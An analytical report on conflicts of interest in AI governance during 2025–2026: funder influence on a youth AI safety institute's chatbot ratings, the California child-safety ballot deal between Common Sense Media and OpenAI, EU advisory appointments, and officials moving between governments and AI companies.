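Her plans for child safety also predated the summit. She had announced an expert panel on the subject in September 2025, eight months earlier. By the time she spoke in Copenhagen, the panel existed, and any proposal to delay children's access to social media depended on its findings. She said that ten member states and the European Parliament already wanted such a delay. The summit could have affected the details or timing of her plans, but nothing in the speech suggests that it did.

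### Do funders get better ratings?

The obvious test is to compare ratings of funders' products with ratings of other companies' products. Common Sense Media and the institute rate products on a five-level scale from minimal to unacceptable risk.

The table's October 2025 rating of ChatGPT comes from Common Sense Media (2025), which assessed OpenAI's video generator, Sora, at the same time. In January, Common Sense Media (2026) called Grok, xAI's chatbot, unsafe for teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute lists the dates for Claude and Google Search. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* reports ChatGPT's earlier rating, and a news summary, *Google Gemini Rated High Risk for Kids and Teens*, gives the other early ratings.

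| Product | Company | Funder? | Rating | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Yes | Moderate | Before October 2025 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Yes | High | 23 October 2025 |
| Sora | OpenAI | Yes | Unacceptable | 23 October 2025 |
| ChatGPT for mental health support | OpenAI | Yes | Unacceptable | 14 November 2025 |
| ChatGPT for Teens | OpenAI | Yes | Unacceptable | By 9 October 2026 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Yes | Minimal | Before October 2025 |
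| Claude | Anthropic | Yes | Moderate | 25 March 2026 |
| Gemini, child and teen versions | Google | No | High | Before October 2025 |
| Meta AI | Meta | No | Unacceptable | Before October 2025 |
| Character.AI | Character.AI | No | Unacceptable | Before October 2025 |
| Grok | xAI | No | Unacceptable | January 2026 |
| Google Search | Google | No | Unacceptable | 14 July 2026 |

("Funder" here means a company that funds the institute now, directly or through its foundation. Most of the ratings are older than the announcement of that funding.)

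Claude, which is made by a funder of the institute, has the best current rating in the table. That could suggest bias, and the decline in ChatGPT's ratings could be cited against it, but neither is strong evidence.

Suppose we take only the latest general rating of each product, which leaves eight. Two of the funders' three products are unacceptable, as are four of the other five. So the funders do slightly better. But if someone dealt out these eight ratings at random, the funders would do at least this well 64% of the time. (There are 56 ways to choose three ratings from the eight, and in 20 of them all three are unacceptable. In the other 36, the funders do as well as they really did, or better.)

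With so few products, only an extreme result would stand out from chance, and even quite strong favouritism could produce a less extreme one. If all five of the other companies' products had been rated unacceptable and none of the funders' three had, the probability of that split arising by chance would be 1 in 56.

Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because nobody has an independent measure of how dangerous each product is. Claude's rating could reflect a safer chatbot or more lenient testing. Comparing the same product over time is also difficult, because both the product and the tests change. The institute warns that its 2025 and 2026 assessments of ChatGPT do not directly measure how the product changed.

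The table has only two ratings since the launch in May, both "unacceptable". One is for a funder's product and the other is for a product of a company that does not fund the institute. The table has no Pinterest product. This could reflect the institute's priorities, since children use chatbots far more for the kinds of conversation that worry it, but the institute could also favour a company by not testing its products.

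### The rating of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute's detailed assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), may be more informative than the table. It covers the set of protections of the same name that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts on similar accounts, about half before the launch and half after it.

The chatbot still refused explicit sexual roleplay, and after the launch it more often encouraged teenagers in distress to talk to a trusted adult. But it offered crisis resources, such as a hotline or a doctor, less often. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for such a resource. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share with any crisis resource fell from 77% to 74%. The institute's threshold for the most severe harms is 95%.

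The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. It called on OpenAI to stop marketing it and to turn off teenagers' access to ChatGPT until independent tests showed that the protections work. Siegel told KQED's *ChatGPT for Teens Has Special Safeguards* (2026) that "we're recommending that teens don't use it", advice that went against OpenAI's commercial interests.

This counts against the simplest worry, that a funder's money buys a gentle report, but it is only one report. A new institute with sceptical critics also has a reason to be publicly tough on a funder, much as an official might be strict to impress future employers. A better sign of independence would be a series of accurate ratings, including mild ones where the product deserves them, after the institute no longer has to prove itself.

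The institute sent OpenAI a draft of the report for factual review and made the corrections it thought were justified, but kept control of the findings. Journalists and auditors often do the same, and it catches mistakes. OpenAI's review raised a serious point about one of the main findings, that linked parents' accounts received no alerts after testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts. OpenAI replied that alerts only start working about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts.

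The institute published this objection and stood by its conclusion. It said some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it did not say how many of each. If most had been linked too recently, the test is weak evidence of how the alerts work for an established account. The finding therefore looks less certain than the institute's wording suggests, though any error would have hurt the funder.

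The assessment describes OpenAI's review but does not mention that the OpenAI Foundation helps to fund the institute. Readers have to find that on the home page. The omission does little harm here because the rating is so harsh that nobody would suspect a favour, but it would matter more if the next version of ChatGPT received a good rating.

The institute rated Google Search unacceptable in July 2026, when its advisers included Giannandrea, who once ran search at Google. This is only mild evidence against loyalty to a former employer, because the product has changed since his time there and advisers may have had no part in the rating.

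### The California ballot measure

Common Sense Media's agenda includes the remedies it asks for as well as its ratings, and it made a deal with OpenAI on those remedies. Reed told Hendrix that the institute will not do advocacy but that Common Sense will continue to. Because the institute is part of Common Sense, the deal matters for both.

In 2025 Common Sense backed the LEAD for Kids Act, a bill by the Californian legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed a milder bill by Senator Steve Padilla, which requires companion chatbots to follow a protocol when users mention suicide and to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI.

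Common Sense then tried to bypass the governor. On 22 October 2025 it filed a ballot initiative, which voters could pass directly. According to Ballotpedia, the initiative would have banned certain chatbots for minors, restricted smartphones in schools and set damages for actual harm that chatbots or social media cause.

In December, OpenAI filed a rival initiative that largely repeated the law Newsom had already signed. CalMatters reported that critics called it a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections. Under the terms of both initiatives, whichever got more "yes" votes would win. Common Sense had good reason to worry about such a contest, because in 2020 Uber, Lyft and other companies had spent $200 million on a successful measure that exempted them from a California employment law.

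On 9 January 2026 the two sides merged their initiatives into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. The merged version would have required companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits and stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence. It would also have banned advertising targeted at children.

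But Common Sense also made concessions. CalMatters reported that the merged measure dropped the school smartphone ban and a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reported that the measure replaced private individuals' right to sue with enforcement by the state's attorney general.

The last concession probably helped OpenAI the most. By March, at least seven families had sued it over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations that they linked to ChatGPT, according to EPIC (2026), an American privacy group. OpenAI also gained from its association with Common Sense. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told KQED that Common Sense has credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents (*OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*). He said building trust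 matters for "the societal license to be able to operate".

Other child-safety groups were unhappy. LAist reported that one advocate's first complaint was that Common Sense and its chief executive, Jim Steyer, had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had lobbied with them for stronger laws. The Wikipedia article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition* adds that early emails asking groups for support reportedly did not disclose OpenAI's involvement. Padilla called the merged measure a breakthrough but thought the Legislature should handle the matter. He said that a constitutional amendment would be hard to revise and that hearings would let the public comment.

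After Common Sense met its critics in February, it and OpenAI put the measure on hold and began negotiating with the Legislature, according to the same Wikipedia article. But in March, EPIC and a coalition of child-safety and technology groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative completely. They argued that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it would set a precedent for companies writing the rules that govern them. Common Sense did not answer these points directly, but told KQED that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it.

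On 26 March Common Sense backed new legislation from Bauer-Kahan, Padilla and Buffy Wicks. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), Steyer complained that children had "no recourse when something goes wrong". The campaign had returned to the Legislature, where it started, and to Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed bill.

In one sense, OpenAI clearly influenced what Common Sense asked for, because the merged measure was weaker than the original in ways that suited OpenAI. But Common Sense could have accepted those terms without any conflict of interest, since a campaigner who expects to lose a very expensive vote may sensibly settle for less. Steyer presented the deal as strategy and said he would use any political tool available.

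The merger came four months before Common Sense named the OpenAI Foundation as a funder of the institute. The grant could have been a reward for the deal, but the deal may also have built enough trust for a grant, or the foundation may have planned to give the money anyway. Knowing when talks about the grant began would help to distinguish these explanations. If they were already under way in January, Common Sense was negotiating over a law with a company whose parent foundation might soon fund some of its work.

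Common Sense's later actions do not look like signs of lasting capture. It backed new legislation within three months, and by the end of the year its institute had told teenagers to stay off ChatGPT. Still, the ballot measure is a better example of how a tie could shape an agenda than anything in the ratings, because outsiders can compare the text from before and after the two sides talked and see which remedies were dropped.

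### OpenAI's plan for an international institute

In June 2026, shortly before a G7 summit in France, OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* called for an international youth AI safety institute, which could draw on the one at Common Sense. It also proposed nine principles for governments. Several, including age estimation, independent audits and a ban on targeted advertising to minors, resemble the merged Californian measure. OpenAI wants the audits to follow common standards and governments to be able to check that companies comply. None of the nine principles would give families a right to sue.

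Reed and Lehane have also appeared together on the programme of an event at OpenAI's forum. This could mean that OpenAI is using Common Sense, a respected nonprofit, to promote the rules it prefers, or equally that Common Sense has persuaded OpenAI to accept rules it would once have fought. Common Sense had been calling for AI guardrails before the merger, and its agreement with the company does not by itself show that the company won.

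The institute has been openly sceptical of some of the remedies OpenAI favours. Torney and Radesky wrote that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. The institute's testers also spent seven days posing as young teenagers on accounts registered to adults, to see whether OpenAI's age estimation would detect them. They talked about middle school and said they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged their age, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

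## The European Union: an industry envoy, expert panels and a former commissioner's strategy

Advisers to the European Commission can influence regulation more directly than the Youth AI Safety Institute, which depends on regulators to adopt its standards. The Commission itself proposes EU laws and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. In June 2026 it made the chair of a large engineering company an adviser and appointed two expert bodies under the AI Act. In September Margrethe Vestager, a former commissioner, helped publish an AI strategy from outside the Commission.

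### Snabe's appointment

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens and a former chief executive of the software company SAP, became the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI on 3 June 2026. He advises Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology.

According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, Snabe's brief covers data centres, chip supply chains, cloud computing, large language models and the use of AI in particular industries. He also advises on how to keep EU law and technological innovation consistent. The job is mainly about getting companies to use AI, but his advice on the law can affect which safety rules those companies face.

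Snabe is unpaid. He has suspended two seats until his mandate ends on 31 March 2027, one on Google Cloud's advisory board and one on the board of C3.ai, an American company that sells AI software to businesses. The Commission said it had carried out a thorough assessment before the appointment to make sure he had no conflict of interest.

The announcement does not explain how the Commission made this assessment. It says only that Snabe has worked in "renowned technological companies", and does not mention Siemens or any change to his role there. This omission is strange, because Siemens is probably his most relevant tie. It sells factory automation and industrial software, which are close to the centre of his brief.

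Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens. In a German company, this board appoints and oversees the managers but does not run the business. He is less involved in the company's daily lobbying than its chief executive is, but he still has a duty to act in the company's interest while he advises the Commission.

The two suspensions are also weaker than resignations. Snabe can return to both boards in April 2027, so he has some reason to stay on good terms with Google and C3.ai. If he owns shares in C3.ai, as directors of American companies usually do, suspending his membership does not affect their value to him. Working for the Commission without pay does not help either, since any pay he receives comes from elsewhere.

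### The objections in Parliament

The appointment was more controversial because, as Haeck reported, it came weeks after Siemens had helped secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who led the Greens' work on AI, said that the company had fought hard against rules for itself and that "now they get to decide how we are going to integrate AI". Centre-left members also questioned the choice, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reports much the same complaint from critics, that the lobby which had weakened the rules would now be writing policy.

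"Decide" is too strong, because Snabe advises the Commission, which makes the decisions. But van Sparrentak's point about lobbying is serious, and it gives outsiders something to check, because Siemens had made clear what it wanted before Snabe, its chair, began advising.

The Commission's main defence was that Snabe's breadth of experience was "not immediately available to the same extent in the Commission". That is likely true, since few officials have run a large software company. A report on industrial AI by people who had never worked in industry might also be useless.

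This is a better argument for consulting Snabe than for making him the author. A Commission official could have written the report and interviewed him for it, along with Siemens's competitors and customers. The Commission would have gained most of the benefit of his experience, and someone with no duty to Siemens would have chosen the recommendations. The Commission might reply that a report by an official would attract less attention from industry, whose cooperation it needs.

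### What the blueprint recommends

Snabe presented his first recommendations on 30 November 2026. He had planned to report in March 2027 but brought the work forward because AI was progressing so quickly, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). At the launch he said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, as Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported.

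The blueprint picks six priority sectors: health, transport, food and farming, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. It proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps to take within 12 months. One is to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15%. It also asks for simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. Gaveas (2026), in *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας*, adds that the blueprint proposes reforms to taxation and the welfare state, which go well beyond what one would expect an engineering company to request.

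Several of these recommendations could help Siemens, but most would help many other organisations too. The table gives the likeliest effects.

| Recommendation | How Siemens could gain | Who else could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler rules | Lower cost of putting AI into its machines and software | Most companies that sell or use AI |
| Advanced manufacturing and robotics | More demand for factory automation | Its competitors, and manufacturers that buy from them |
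| AI for preventive healthcare | More sales at Siemens Healthineers, in which it is a major shareholder | Patients, hospitals and other medical companies |
| 15% of world computing capacity | More sales of electrical equipment for data centres | Chipmakers, builders and cloud companies, perhaps including Google |
| Certification of AI models | Easier choice of models to build into products, but extra costs if its own models need certificates | Testing companies and other buyers of AI |
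| Precision agriculture | Little | Farmers and makers of farm machinery |

So Siemens would probably gain if the Commission followed the blueprint, but that alone does not show that Snabe favoured the company. The Commission asked for a report on industrial AI, and an author with no company ties would very likely have included manufacturing and robotics too. A recommendation that helped Siemens much more than its rivals would be stronger evidence of favouritism, but none of those listed above clearly does.

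The recommendation for simpler rules is the closest to what Siemens had lobbied for. "Simpler" could mean fewer duplicate forms, which almost everyone would welcome, or weaker duties to test products before selling them. But the EU had agreed to relax its AI rules before Snabe took up his post, so he did not have to persuade von der Leyen that this was needed. More likely, she chose an adviser who already agreed with her. If so, her choice may have affected the agenda more than anything he did afterwards.

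The week before the blueprint came out, the Commission had also proposed a fund to invest in European technology companies.

Von der Leyen welcomed the document, calling its recommendations concrete and far-sighted, according to *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (Cuomo, 2026). But the Commission has promised only to review them and has asked the public for comments. The better test of Snabe's influence will be which of the ten initiatives appear in legislation and whether the Commission had already planned them.

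### The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

In June 2026 the Commission also appointed the AI Act's two expert bodies, a 60-member Scientific Panel and a 174-member Advisory Forum. It presented the forum's members the same day it announced Snabe. The two bodies treat company ties in nearly opposite ways.

The Commission had to choose Scientific Panel members who had scientific or technical expertise and were independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The panel helps the Commission's AI Office work out how to test the most capable models and which of them pose risks serious enough to need extra rules.

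The Advisory Forum includes companies on purpose. Its members come from academia, civil society and industry, including small businesses and startups, according to ALLAI (2026), a Dutch responsible-AI organisation whose president, Catelijne Muller, is a member. The forum advises on matters such as technical standards and problems in applying the law. Its members can therefore say that a standard is unworkable or a deadline too short, but the power to send a formal alert about a dangerous model belongs to the panel.

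Questions about standards affect far more products than alerts do. Under the AI Act, a company that follows the EU's official technical standards for high-risk systems can generally presume that it has met the legal requirements those standards cover. Someone who persuades the EU to accept a looser standard in effect loosens the law for every company that follows that standard.

Robert Kilian, who was appointed to the forum, is the chief legal officer of Noxtua, which makes AI for lawyers, and a board member of the German AI Association. Noxtua's *Dr. Robert Kilian appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) said that he "will represent European AI companies in Brussels" and described the forum's advice as independent. It is hard for one person to represent companies and give independent advice if "independent" means having no stake in the advice, but it may mean only that the forum is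 independent of the Commission.

Kilian's tie is less troubling than it would be on the Scientific Panel because everyone knows whose interests he represents. Readers can discount his advice accordingly and compare it with Muller's. The arrangement works like a negotiation between known parties, and it is fair if they have roughly equal strength.

ALLAI's announcement names three groups but not the size of each. If each had a third of the seats, 58 members would come from industry. Even an exact count by employer would give only a minimum for company ties, and the true number could be much higher. Kilian would be counted under his current employer, but a professor who had a research grant from an AI company, or who had left such a company the year before, would probably be counted as an academic.

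The forum's size may also matter more than its balance. If each of the 174 members spoke for three minutes, a single round would take nearly nine hours, so most of the useful work will have to happen in writing or in smaller groups. That favours members whose employers pay them to write long submissions, which large companies can afford more easily than charities can.

### Vestager's part in the September strategy

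Vestager advises from outside the Commission as one of the 14 members of the Senior Expert Council behind *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues, 2026), published in mid-September. The other members include the economists Philippe Aghion and Daron Acemoglu, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former Irish prime minister Leo Varadkar.

The strategy mainly aims to guarantee Europe access to the most capable AI systems, either by securing access to foreign ones or by building its own. It concentrates on the first option because the second would be extremely expensive. It also recommends that European countries that control important parts of the chip supply chain use that control as leverage. The best example, as Stanciuc noted, is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to make advanced chips.

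Seven research leads, not Vestager, led the writing, and the council's members reviewed drafts and gave advice. The strategy is not a consensus document, and contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. But Vestager has publicly promoted it, saying when it came out, "We cannot allow Europe to become a playground for foreign powers." Two weeks later, *Margrethe Vestager slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026) reported her view that Europe's window would close in three to five years, which she said was not long to build and develop so much.

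The headline of Stanciuc's article mentions a Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner, but neither led the drafting. The seven people who did might have struggled to get the same coverage on their own.

The project's rules on industry are stricter than those the Commission applied to Snabe. The project took no money, commissions or editorial direction from any company, government or EU institution, and everyone took part in a personal capacity. A few people from industry commented on drafts, but they had no vote or veto, and the other contributors could ignore their comments. Anton Osika of Lovable, the Swedish maker of an AI coding tool, sits on the council and is presumably one of these industry commenters, since *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* marks his name with an asterisk.

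These rules let a project use companies' knowledge without giving the companies control of the result. But the statement about funding does not mention charities or foundations, and a persuasive comment can change a draft even when the authors are free to ignore it.

The strategy does not seem to reflect Vestager's other interests. She co-hosted the Copenhagen summit on children and AI in May, the month work on the strategy began. The strategy calls child safety important and urgent but leaves it out of its scope.

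### What the Commission approved after she left

By June 2026, the Commission's register had three entries for Vestager. None was for the strategy, although work on it had started the month before and she was still within her two-year notice period. The register also did not list the summit or her advisory role at the think tank EUROPA.

These gaps do not show that she broke a rule. Reviewing drafts or hosting an event may not count as a new occupation. She may also have told the Commission about some of this work, and it may not have needed to make a formal decision.

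Such a register gives little information about influence. Vestager has many more chances to affect EU policy on AI by advising on a strategy addressed to EU leaders than by chairing a university board in Denmark, but only the board position produced an entry. A journalist who relied on the register would learn about most of her formal jobs but little about her part in the debate about AI.

### The 15% target

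The September strategy and Snabe's blueprint both set a target for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Stanciuc put Europe's current share at about 5%. Meeting the target would require more than tripling Europe's capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. If the world's capacity doubled by 2030, for example, Europe would need six times what it has today and would have to build a quarter of all the capacity added.

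Vestager's group may have given Snabe the number, since the strategy came out 11 weeks before the blueprint, but the publication dates don't prove it. The group worked on the strategy from May to September, and Snabe took up his post in June, so the two projects overlapped for about three months. Snabe's team could have found the figure in the published strategy, or Vestager's group could have heard it in Brussels while still drafting.

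No one is known to have written both documents. Snabe is neither on the strategy's Senior Expert Council nor one of its research leads. However, he consulted widely among companies, policymakers and social partners, and some of them may well have advised on the strategy too. If the blueprint cited the strategy, that would prove that Snabe's team had read it, but they could still have chosen the figure first and looked for support afterwards.

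Both groups may also have started from the same Commission goal. In 2025, before either project existed, the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. If the groups took 5% as the current share, tripling it would give 15%. They may also have chosen 15% because it is a round number.

The match between the two figures is weaker evidence that Snabe took his from the strategy the more reasons people had to choose 15% independently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that someone who hadn't yet seen the blueprint put the chance that he would use the strategy's figure at 30%. If he would otherwise have been equally likely to choose 10%, 15%, 20% or 25%, the figures would match by accident a quarter of the time. Seeing the match should then raise the 30% to about 63% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25)). But if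 the Commission's earlier goal made 15% the obvious choice, and he would have picked it 60% of the time anyway, the match should raise the 30% to only about 42% (0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6)).

An early draft of the blueprint would be much better evidence. If a draft from August had a target of 10% and one from late September had 15% with the same reasoning as the strategy, it would be hard to believe that the strategy had no effect. Records of meetings between the two groups would help too.

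Even then, Vestager's own influence would be uncertain, because the figure could have come from one of the research leads. Such influence would not be improper, because her group published its proposals in the hope that the Commission would adopt them. There is no sign that she has a private interest in data centres or privately pressed former colleagues on a company's behalf, either of which would be more worrying.

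The match weakens the complaint against Snabe over the computing target, which is among the most expensive items in his blueprint and one Siemens could profit from. A group that took no company money and gave its industry members no vote recommended exactly the same figure, so his post at Siemens is not needed to explain why he chose it. The suspicion is stronger for simpler rules for industrial AI, but the same comparison is not possible there because the September strategy did not cover how to help companies adopt AI.

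## The United States and Britain: moves between AI institutes, governments and AI companies

The classic revolving door is easier to find in the United States and Britain than in Brussels. People who founded or led the two countries' government AI safety institutes have gone to work for AI companies. Both institutes also dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, though the dates don't fit very well with a link between the name changes and the moves to industry.

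### Who moved, and when

Rishi Sunak announced Britain's institute as prime minister and became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. Liam Booth-Smith, once the chief of staff at Downing Street, had joined Anthropic five months earlier, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). (ACOBA, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, is the committee that cleared Philip Hammond's bank job.)

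In the United States, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, announced her departure in early February 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and later joined Anthropic. Laurie Locascio had already left the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the institute, to run a private standards organisation.

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, started as director of the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on a Monday in April 2026. The White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which quotes *The Washington Post*. Officials disliked that he had worked at Anthropic, which was fighting with the administration. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the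 official account, in which the Commerce Department thanked Burns and said it had "decided to move in a different direction".

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised the White House on AI until March 2026, when Reuters reported that he was stepping down.

| Person | Old post | New post | Date of move |
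|---|---|---|---|
| Laurie Locascio | Director of NIST | Head of the American National Standards Institute | Start of 2025 |
| David Sacks | Partner at Craft Ventures, which he remained | White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency | January 2025 |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Downing Street chief of staff until May 2024 | External affairs, Anthropic | May 2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister until July 2024 | Senior adviser, Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 |
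| Collin Burns | Researcher at Anthropic, earlier at OpenAI | Director of the US centre, for four days | April 2026 |
| Chris Fall | Former director of the Energy Department's Office of Science | Director of the US centre until July 2026 | April 2026 |
| Arvind Raman | Director of NIST, formerly an engineering dean at Purdue University | Also acting director of the US centre | July 2026 |

Anthropic appears in three of the table's rows, but this is weak evidence that it hires the most officials. OpenAI also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, to its board of directors in 2024, and later hired George Osborne, a former British finance minister.

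### Sunak's file

As prime minister, Sunak was responsible for the government's AI policy. He led the effort to hold the international AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and his government passed a law that gave Britain's competition regulator more power over large technology companies.

His dealings with Anthropic were limited, according to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that job. He met its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at one round table in May 2023, and the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic. He said the company contacted him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the job as a reward.

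Sunak described the role as part-time and "akin to operating as an internal think tank". He would give Anthropic's senior managers his views on economic and geopolitical trends and donate his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife set up.

The committee attached five conditions. One, with no end date, forbids him to use privileged information from his time in office. The other four ran for two years from his last day as a minister:

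- He could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, or use his contacts there to help it.
- He could not advise Anthropic on bids or contracts relating to the government's work.
- He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics, and not where his decisions as prime minister would create a conflict.
- He could not start any contact with the government on Anthropic's behalf.

These conditions are less strict than they look because the two years began when Sunak left office in July 2024. More than half of that time had passed when he took the job, and the four temporary conditions expired in July 2026. Members of Parliament face a separate ban on paid lobbying, but he can now advise Anthropic on British AI policy without breaching the committee's conditions, provided that he doesn't use privileged information.

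Sunak's Microsoft job came with much the same conditions, but there was a longer history of dealings with the company. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) describes an agreement that the government signed after Sunak left office, covering about £9 billion of public spending on Microsoft's services over five years. While in office, he had announced a £2.5 billion investment by Microsoft in Britain and met OpenAI one-to-one when Microsoft was its largest investor. His government's competition law could hurt Microsoft, however. An official inquiry into cloud computing recommended that the regulator consider using its new powers on the company.

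The file makes an explicit deal look unlikely, especially with Anthropic. But in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, a company can build a reputation for rewarding helpful officials without speaking to them in advance. A minister now deciding how strictly to regulate AI can see that Sunak, who favoured light regulation as prime minister, found work at two AI companies. Sunak's decision to give away his pay weakens that signal, although the charity he founded still benefits.

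Booth-Smith's job may matter more for day-to-day policy than Sunak's because it was in external affairs, while Sunak's role was internal. Anthropic promised that other senior staff, such as its policy team, would handle its contact with the British government. The committee also imposed conditions on Booth-Smith.

### Sacks's file

Sacks moved in the opposite direction, without fully leaving his old job. Trump chose him in December 2024 to guide policy on AI and cryptocurrency, and Fortune (2024) reported that the appointment would not require him to sell or publicly disclose his assets. He worked unpaid as a "special government employee", a temporary position whose holders may serve up to 130 days in any 365 and may continue to be paid by a private employer.

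A limit of 130 days a year averages two and a half days a week. In September 2025, Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had exceeded it (Senator Warren's office, 2025). They calculated that someone who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached the limit on 25 July. His firm said he was dividing his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay within the limit. Outsiders could not check this because the White House had not published how many days he had worked.

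American law generally bars officials from taking part in government matters that affect their own investments, unless they have a waiver. Sacks received two waivers in March 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI.

He and Craft Ventures had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to Weiss (2025). According to the waiver, which Warren quoted in an earlier letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), his remaining stakes in private cryptocurrency companies made up less than 3.8% of his investments. The White House judged this interest "not so substantial" as to affect his work. However, a small percentage can still be a large sum for someone this rich. If his investments were worth $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million.

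David Sacks, Trump's tech adviser, sold stakes in companies including Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). The *New York Times*'s *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) found that his public filings did not give the value of his remaining stakes or the dates of his sales. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether he profited from his time in government.

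Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon issued in advance. Sacks replied that the job had cost him a lot of money, since he had sold promising investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. According to the text that Warren quoted from the cryptocurrency waiver, however, the White House had to consult that office but made the decision itself.

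In December 2025 Sacks helped to shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months. Fewer state rules would probably help many of the companies in Sacks's portfolio. But even if he had sold every share, he could still have believed, as many investors do, that state laws were bad for start-ups. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who opposed the order, said Sacks's judgement bothered him more than his conflicts of interest.

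Sunak's conditions limited what he could do for his new employers, whereas Sacks's waivers let him make policy that the law would otherwise have barred him from making. Burns lost his post over a past job, under the same White House that had let Sacks keep current investments. The administration apparently objected more to a tie to a company it was fighting than to a financial interest in the industry.

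### Boards with companies or former officials in the seats

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, along with academics, civil rights leaders and public officials. In November 2024 the department published a framework it had developed with the board, which listed voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. The board effectively ended in January 2025, when the new administration dismissed the members of the department's advisory committees.

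Companies helped write a list of their own duties, and the list was not binding. The department had no general power to regulate AI models, so a board without executives would probably have produced a voluntary framework too. The lack of binding duties is therefore weak evidence of capture. A draft containing a duty that the companies then had removed would be stronger evidence.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology now gives industry a larger share of its seats. Taylor (2026) reported in *White House Announces PCAST Members* that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies, and almost none were university scientists. The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Sacks kept a government role as the council's co-chair after he left the adviser's post.

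Trump has commissioned a report from this council on the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Several members' companies have already made their positions public, so readers can compare them with the report's recommendations. The members' company ties will look less important if the report recommends a binding rule that those companies have opposed. If it recommends only voluntary measures, readers will struggle to tell whether it reflects the members' interests or the president's preference, since he had already asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing".

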